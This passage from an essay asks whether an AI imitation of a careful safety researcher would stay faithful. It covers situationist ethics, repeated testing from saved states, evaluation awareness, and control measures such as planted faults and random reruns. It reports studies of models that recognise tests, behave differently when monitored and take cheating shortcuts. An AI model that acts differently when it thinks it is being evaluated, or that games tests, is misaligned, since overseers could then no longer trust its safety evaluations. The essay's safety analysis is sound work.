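An imitation that starts out faithful may not stay faithful. *Stable Personas* (2026) describes models that kept giving consistent accounts of their assigned characteristics while AI observers saw those characteristics fade over a conversation. Some of this fading may not be real, since later topics may have offered fewer chances to show the characteristics, and the AI observers may judge longer texts differently. Still, R's imitation would have to stay in character through tasks far longer than these conversations.

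Giving the work more structure may reduce the problem. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which simulated students with different levels of ADHD characteristics, found that structured conversations made five models' behavior more stable. The simulated students with moderate characteristics were the least stable, and the researchers suggest that partial or borderline characteristics in general could be less stable. If so, a caricature of a fanatically careful researcher would be easier to maintain than an accurate imitation of R, who is presumably careful about some things and relaxed about others.

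Other research has found that models' self-descriptions are unstable. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same questionnaires more than once. The models' scores varied significantly more than the people's, and changes in wording strongly affected the models' answers. Whether or not an imitation's self-descriptions are stable, the laboratory should judge it by what it does.

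### Whose reactions the imitation would have

Suppose R and another researcher, S, have worked in the same open laboratory and have identical records, but R would stay careful when alone and S would not. Complete emulations of R and S would behave differently in the solitary job, just as R and S would. Imitations trained in the same way on the identical records would behave alike, apart from random variation, so at least one of them would not behave like its original. Better training could not fix this, because the records do not show how R and S differ when alone.

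Real records are never identical, and small differences in how R and S explain their decisions might distinguish them. But the model has to use other sources to fill in whatever the records leave open. It might draw on what it has learned about researchers in general, and the imitation would then do roughly what a typical researcher would do. A situationist could consider that a reasonable guess about R. The model might also rely on habits from its training as an assistant.

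The laboratory could tell these possibilities apart only by comparing changes in behavior. In this invented example, each figure is the share of faults reported:

| | With colleagues | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| R | 95% | 90% |
| Imitation of R | 95% | 60% |
| S | 95% | 50% |
| Imitation of S | 95% | 60% |

Both imitations look perfect when colleagues are present. When they work alone, both fall to 60% even though they imitate different people, which suggests that the reaction comes from the model rather than the person imitated. Researchers who tested only the imitation of S might have thought it fairly faithful, since 60% is close to 50%.

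The evidence on individuals gives some reason to expect this pattern. Peng and colleagues' twins varied less than the people they imitated on 154 of 164 outcomes. They also predicted individuals less well where people might want to make a good impression, and there they seemed more likely than the people themselves to give the respectable answer. Whether to admit a mistake is a question of this kind. Park and colleagues' results are more favorable to imitations, but only for attitudes and personality.

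An unfaithful imitation could behave better than R. If R would have let the flawed test through but the model's own habits led the imitation to report it, the laboratory would benefit from the mismatch. But it would be relying on the model's trustworthiness instead of R's, and ten years of vetting R provide no evidence about the model's.

None of these studies compares an imitation of a named expert with that expert when both are under the same pressure. Na and colleagues changed the rules but also changed the players. Park and colleagues compared imitations with the people they imitated in games played for money, but only the humans could win any. The model was predicting someone else's choices and had no stake in them. R's imitation would be making decisions in its own job, and those decisions would affect its own score.

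## How can a copy be tested and placed if its conduct depends on circumstances?

If a laboratory cannot predict from R's record how her copy will behave, it can still choose the circumstances the copy works in and test the copy before anything important depends on it.

### Keeping the copy in familiar conditions

Because he doubts the strength of character, Doris advises people to worry less about becoming able to withstand any temptation and more about which features of their surroundings affect what they do. He suggests acting early, since it is easier to refuse a flirtatious colleague's dinner invitation over the phone than to resist temptation at a candlelit dinner. Someone who gives in may deserve more blame for accepting the invitation than for what followed.

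For a copy, the easy moment comes before anyone switches it on, when R and the laboratory could decide what work it will do, who will check it, and what will happen if it misses a target. Doris also distinguishes between imitating an ideally virtuous person and taking her advice. The virtuous person could safely go to the dinner herself, but she would tell an ordinary person to stay at home. Similarly, the laboratory should ask what conditions a wise adviser who knew R's weaknesses would recommend for her copy.

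Wei Dai has described a more thorough form of protection, in which an emulation lives with other people in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. There it would not meet the unfamiliar situations that he thinks could disrupt human values, and powerful outsiders could not manipulate it. He had in mind people whose considered judgments would ultimately guide an AI, not employees with deadlines. He also thought that using such emulations directly would take too much computing power.

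In R's case, the familiar environment would be her old laboratory. The office would be easier to simulate than the colleagues. Colleagues who could question the copy at a hundred times human speed would also have to be emulations, and if they were copies of R, they would overlook the same things she does. Scripted colleagues would cost less but might never ask an awkward question. If the laboratory presented them as real, the copy's good conduct would also depend on a deception it could discover.

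The best objection to keeping a copy in familiar conditions is that laboratories usually want it for unfamiliar work. A copy that stayed in R's old job, with the same speed and the same share of other people's attention, would be about as useful as a second R. A second R would be worth having in a field short of researchers, but this arrangement does not scale well. If each copy needed a tenth of a human colleague's working time, 1,000 copies would need 100 full-time reviewers.

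The laboratory would also have to know which situations to avoid. Sarkissian (2010), in *Minor Tweaks, Major Payoffs*, points out that if being a minute late or finding a dime can change what people do, nobody can tell the safe situations from the dangerous ones. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the evidence is weakest for such trivial influences. His stronger objections are that some situations, such as visiting one's in-laws, are practically unavoidable, and that moral commitments sometimes require people to enter bad ones. Somebody has to examine dangerous new AI systems, for example, often in a hurry.

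Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute a similar objection to Kamtekar and call it unfair to Doris, since someone who can't avoid a situation can at least be aware of its dangers. But Doris himself doubts that awareness helps much. He writes that people who know about Milgram's experiments would probably refuse to obey in a very similar one, yet fail to notice the same pressure at a seminar or in a meeting.

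As a compromise, the laboratory could give the copy new systems to examine but keep the conditions that made R careful. It doesn't yet know which conditions those were, but it could find out by experiment.

### Running the same mind many times

Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, imagines a "virtue-battery", a set of tests that people could use to learn which local traits they have and then plan their lives around situations that suit them. He thinks psychology is nowhere near producing one. Part of the difficulty is that someone whom researchers have tempted once will remember it and approach the next temptation differently, and may suspect a trick.

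Experimenters can start a copy from the same saved state in every trial, with no memory of the others, and vary a single circumstance at random. If its conduct then differs by more than chance would explain, that circumstance must be the cause. No experiment on humans can hold the person this constant.

Suppose the laboratory gives R's copy a flawed test 600 times. In half of the trials, chosen at random, the instructions say that a colleague will rerun the result, and in the other half they say that nobody will. The copy accepts the flawed test in 3 of the 300 trials that mention a colleague and in 30 of the other 300. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 13. R's record could not show whether she reported faults partly because colleagues might find them, but this experiment would show whether her copy does. If each trial took two hours of the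 copy's time and the copy ran a hundred times as fast as a human, all 600 would take 12 hours.

Circumstances may also matter in combination. R's copy would face at least seven changes, from having fewer colleagues to working beside other copies. If each can be present or absent, there are 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take 38,400 trials, or 32 days on one machine.

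If the copy reports faults reliably in tests that match its real job, the laboratory no longer needs to know whether R would have reported them or whether the copy is faithful to her.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the copy handles the flawed test well in all 300 trials. If it fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. When *p* is 1%, that is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.049. A copy that failed at least 1% of the time would therefore have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in every trial, so the laboratory can put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

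That may not be low enough. The last column below shows what would happen over 1,000 real decisions if the failure rate were at the limit.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate consistent with them (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

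Failures are more informative than successes. Alfano compares a virtue such as honesty to a coin with two heads. A toss that lands heads is hardly any evidence that the coin has two heads, but one that lands tails proves that it doesn't. He counts honesty and trustworthiness among the "high-fidelity" virtues, which require near-perfect consistency, and suggests that a handful of frauds in a decades-long career may be enough to disqualify a scientist. The laboratory would learn more from a single trial in which the copy knowingly accepted a flawed test than from dozens in which it didn't.

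The 1% limit also holds only if the trials are independent. If the laboratory wrote only ten scenarios and ran each 30 times, and the copy always does the same thing in the same scenario, the laboratory has made only ten independent observations. These are consistent with the copy failing in up to 26% of scenarios of that type.

The limit applies only to the kinds of situation the laboratory sampled. If no trial resembled 5% of the copy's work, the copy could fail every time in that 5%, and its overall failure rate could be almost 6% despite the 300 clean trials. The scenarios should include severe pressure, since one good decision under pressure can count for as much as many easy ones, but the laboratory's staff can include only the pressures they think of.

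### A test is also a circumstance

The copy might recognize a trial and behave differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests *evaluation awareness*, and current AI models have it to some degree. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. At the best layer, it distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of real use with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and attributes the ability mainly to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and much less to model size. R's imitation would probably need such training.

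A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily change its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

Newer models may respond more strongly to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious chance to cheat, and it took a shortcut 34% of the time. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative, and because peralice chose a line that had looked especially revealing in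 earlier work, other wordings might have had less effect. Still, R's copy would need an experiment like this one, which changed only one circumstance.

The size of the effect also depends on which value is involved. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule requiring them to set aside some value, such as sympathy. Models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers. Averaged over 32 values, the gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points. About a quarter of the variation in these gaps came from particular pairings of model and value. A model can therefore be steady about one value but respond strongly to monitoring when another is involved, as we would expect from an if-then profile.

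Models can behave worse during tests than in real use, so a laboratory can't correct its test results by assuming that they always behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' performance on a test of whether they respect warnings with their conduct in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

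The models' guesses about what the test measured seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact gaps are uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that a model may also behave badly in tests because it realizes that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences.

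Developers have not solved this problem. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepted in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognize evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. Another LessWrong user, cheema (2026), notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not estimate whether this awareness made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

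More realistic tests help. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company. It varied the purpose of the research, the type of activity, the model's autonomy and whether the model faced replacement, which comes close to what R's copy would need. The models it tested could not reliably tell records of these simulations from records of real use, though two of them could distinguish tests from real use when prompted to. OpenAI also warns, according to Infobae, that a test that seemed real to one generation of models may be recognized as a test by the next.

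An emulation of R could be harder to fool than any of these models, because she has spent ten years around safety tests and knows how people design them. The laboratory might do better to plant known faults in the copy's real work. Even if the copy knew about this practice, it could not tell which faults were planted, so it could not behave differently during tests. This works only if the planted faults look like natural ones, and only as long as the laboratory keeps planting them.

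### Whether such tests would be cruel

Alfano says that finding out whether someone is a saint would mean "systematically tempting and tormenting the poor person", which no ethics committee would welcome. If an emulation can suffer, the same objection applies to testing R's copy. The 38,400 two-hour trials would add up to nearly nine years of experience, much of it under pressure, and the laboratory would discard the copy's memories after each trial.

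R could consent before the laboratory copied her, but her copy might later change its mind, and a copy that restarts every two hours cannot develop a complaint over a longer period. The laboratory could use only mild pressure and run fewer trials, but it would then know least about the situations in which the copy is most likely to fail.

### Arranging circumstances that support good conduct

People also create situations for one another. Sarkissian draws on Confucian ethics, which attends closely to tone of voice, expression and manners, to argue that small changes in how we act can improve how others respond. One of his examples is a game in which players do best by cooperating. Two-thirds of participants cooperated when researchers called it the Community Game, but only one-third did when they called it the Wall Street Game. How cooperative participants seemed to their dormitory neighbors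 made little difference.

Sarkissian also describes how small gifts influence doctors. Guidelines in 1991 limited gifts from drug companies to $100, on the assumption that pens and calendars were harmless. Later studies linked even these to changes in what doctors prescribed, although doctors regularly denied being influenced. This evidence is closer to R's situation than the experiments on helping strangers, because it concerns experienced professionals doing their own work. However, drug companies may have given more to doctors who already liked their products, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

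If small cues matter this much, the laboratory should think about how managers address the copy. A manager could request the same review by asking "How soon can you clear this?" or "What would make you doubt this?", but the two questions suggest different priorities.

Alfano agrees that people should design their surroundings, though he sees no support for Sarkissian's claim that we influence situations as much as they influence us. He calls the resulting conduct *factitious virtue*, meaning that it resembles virtue because the situation supports it. Epicurus's followers decorated household objects with his image to remind themselves to act as if he were watching. In an experiment that Alfano cites, users of a university tearoom paid for drinks through an unsupervised box. They paid 2.76 times as much per cup in weeks when a picture of eyes hung nearby as in weeks when the picture showed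 flowers.

That effect is suspiciously large for a small photograph, and other famous nudges to honesty have failed. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed them first instead of at the end. The researchers later failed to replicate this. In 2021 the journal retracted the paper, after other researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in its field experiment on the mileage drivers reported to an insurer. If a laboratory made R's copy sign a pledge before each review, it might feel safer without the copy being any more honest. The laboratory could check by running the copy from a saved state with and without the pledge.

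Larger changes to the copy's circumstances are more likely to work. Alfano reports that full obedience in Milgram's experiments fell from 65% to 20% when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. It fell to 40% when the victim was in the same room, and to 30% when participants had to press the victim's hand onto the electrode. Managers could therefore stay away from the copy while it is deciding, and the laboratory could make the copy more vividly aware of the people an unsafe system might harm.

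Dissent may help even more, since most of Milgram's participants stopped once two authorities disagreed. The laboratory could appoint a reviewer whose job is to argue against accepting each test. The reviewer should not be another copy of R or be scored on output. This would replace some of the social support that Merritt thinks character needs.

The main weakness of factitious virtue is that it lasts only as long as the arrangement that supports it. Someone has to pay the dissenting reviewer and put up with the delays. Managers' conduct also depends on circumstances, so a manager who is behind schedule will be tempted to drop the reviewer.

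### Relying less on character

The remaining option is to rely less on the copy's character. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI systems with strange, inhuman motives, which will be disastrous once the systems are powerful enough. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a 2025 reply, Carlsmith accepts that the motives may well be strange, but he thinks an AI would need exactly the right values only if people meant to let it pursue its long-term goals without limit. In his view, an AI that follows instructions needs to behave safely in the situations it actually meets that give it a real chance to act against its overseers.

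He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs elsewhere. Such an AI could still be honest whenever it matters. Two honest people may disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases and still both be reliable in an unusual real one. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would, but they identify most new pictures of cats correctly.

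If Carlsmith is right, a laboratory that wants a careful reviewer could use whatever system reports faults most reliably in the job itself, and wouldn't have to copy anyone. He also recommends restricting what an AI can do, so that less depends on its motives.

Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make an AI's conduct harder to predict in new cases, and he considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives in systems smarter than humans. R's copy has an advantage here, since surveys of scientists at least suggest what to watch for. The advantage is smaller than it seems, because knowing that a system reacts as a human would is useful only if we know how humans react in the situation, and nobody has ever lived as R's copy would.

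Carlsmith's concern also differs from the laboratory's. He mostly worries about AI systems that seize power or resist shutdown, and he can tolerate odd behavior that stops short of this. If R's copy accepted a flawed test, it would not be seeking power, but it might let through a system that does. Carlsmith's plan begins with accurate evaluations of whether an AI follows instructions, so it leaves little room for carelessness in whoever carries them out.

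### The four approaches applied to R's copy

The laboratory could first test the copy from a saved state to learn which of R's old conditions it needs, and then provide them. The tests might show, for example, that the copy stays careful at high speed if it expects a colleague to read its reasoning, but becomes careless when its score depends on output. The laboratory could then keep running the copy at high speed, stop scoring it on output, and hire someone to read its reasoning. It could also have the copy only recommend whether to accept a test, and let someone else decide.

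| Approach | What the laboratory would do | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | Keep human colleagues and shared data wherever the work allows | The fast, solitary work for which it wanted a copy |
| Direct testing | Run trials from a saved state and plant faults in real work | Situations nobody thought of, and faults that don't look like the planted ones |
| Supportive circumstances | Drop the output score and appoint a dissenting reviewer | Days when managers suspend these arrangements |
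| Less reliance on character | Let the copy recommend while others decide | Faults that the copy never mentions and the others don't find |

If the copy notices a new kind of fault near a deadline and doesn't report it, all of these checks could miss it. The last protection is for humans to rerun some of the tests the copy has approved. If they rerun a random 5%, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly approved test when there are 59, but only a 5% chance when there is one. Random checks would therefore expose a bad habit fairly quickly but usually miss a single lapse, so humans should rerun every test that is essential to a safety case.
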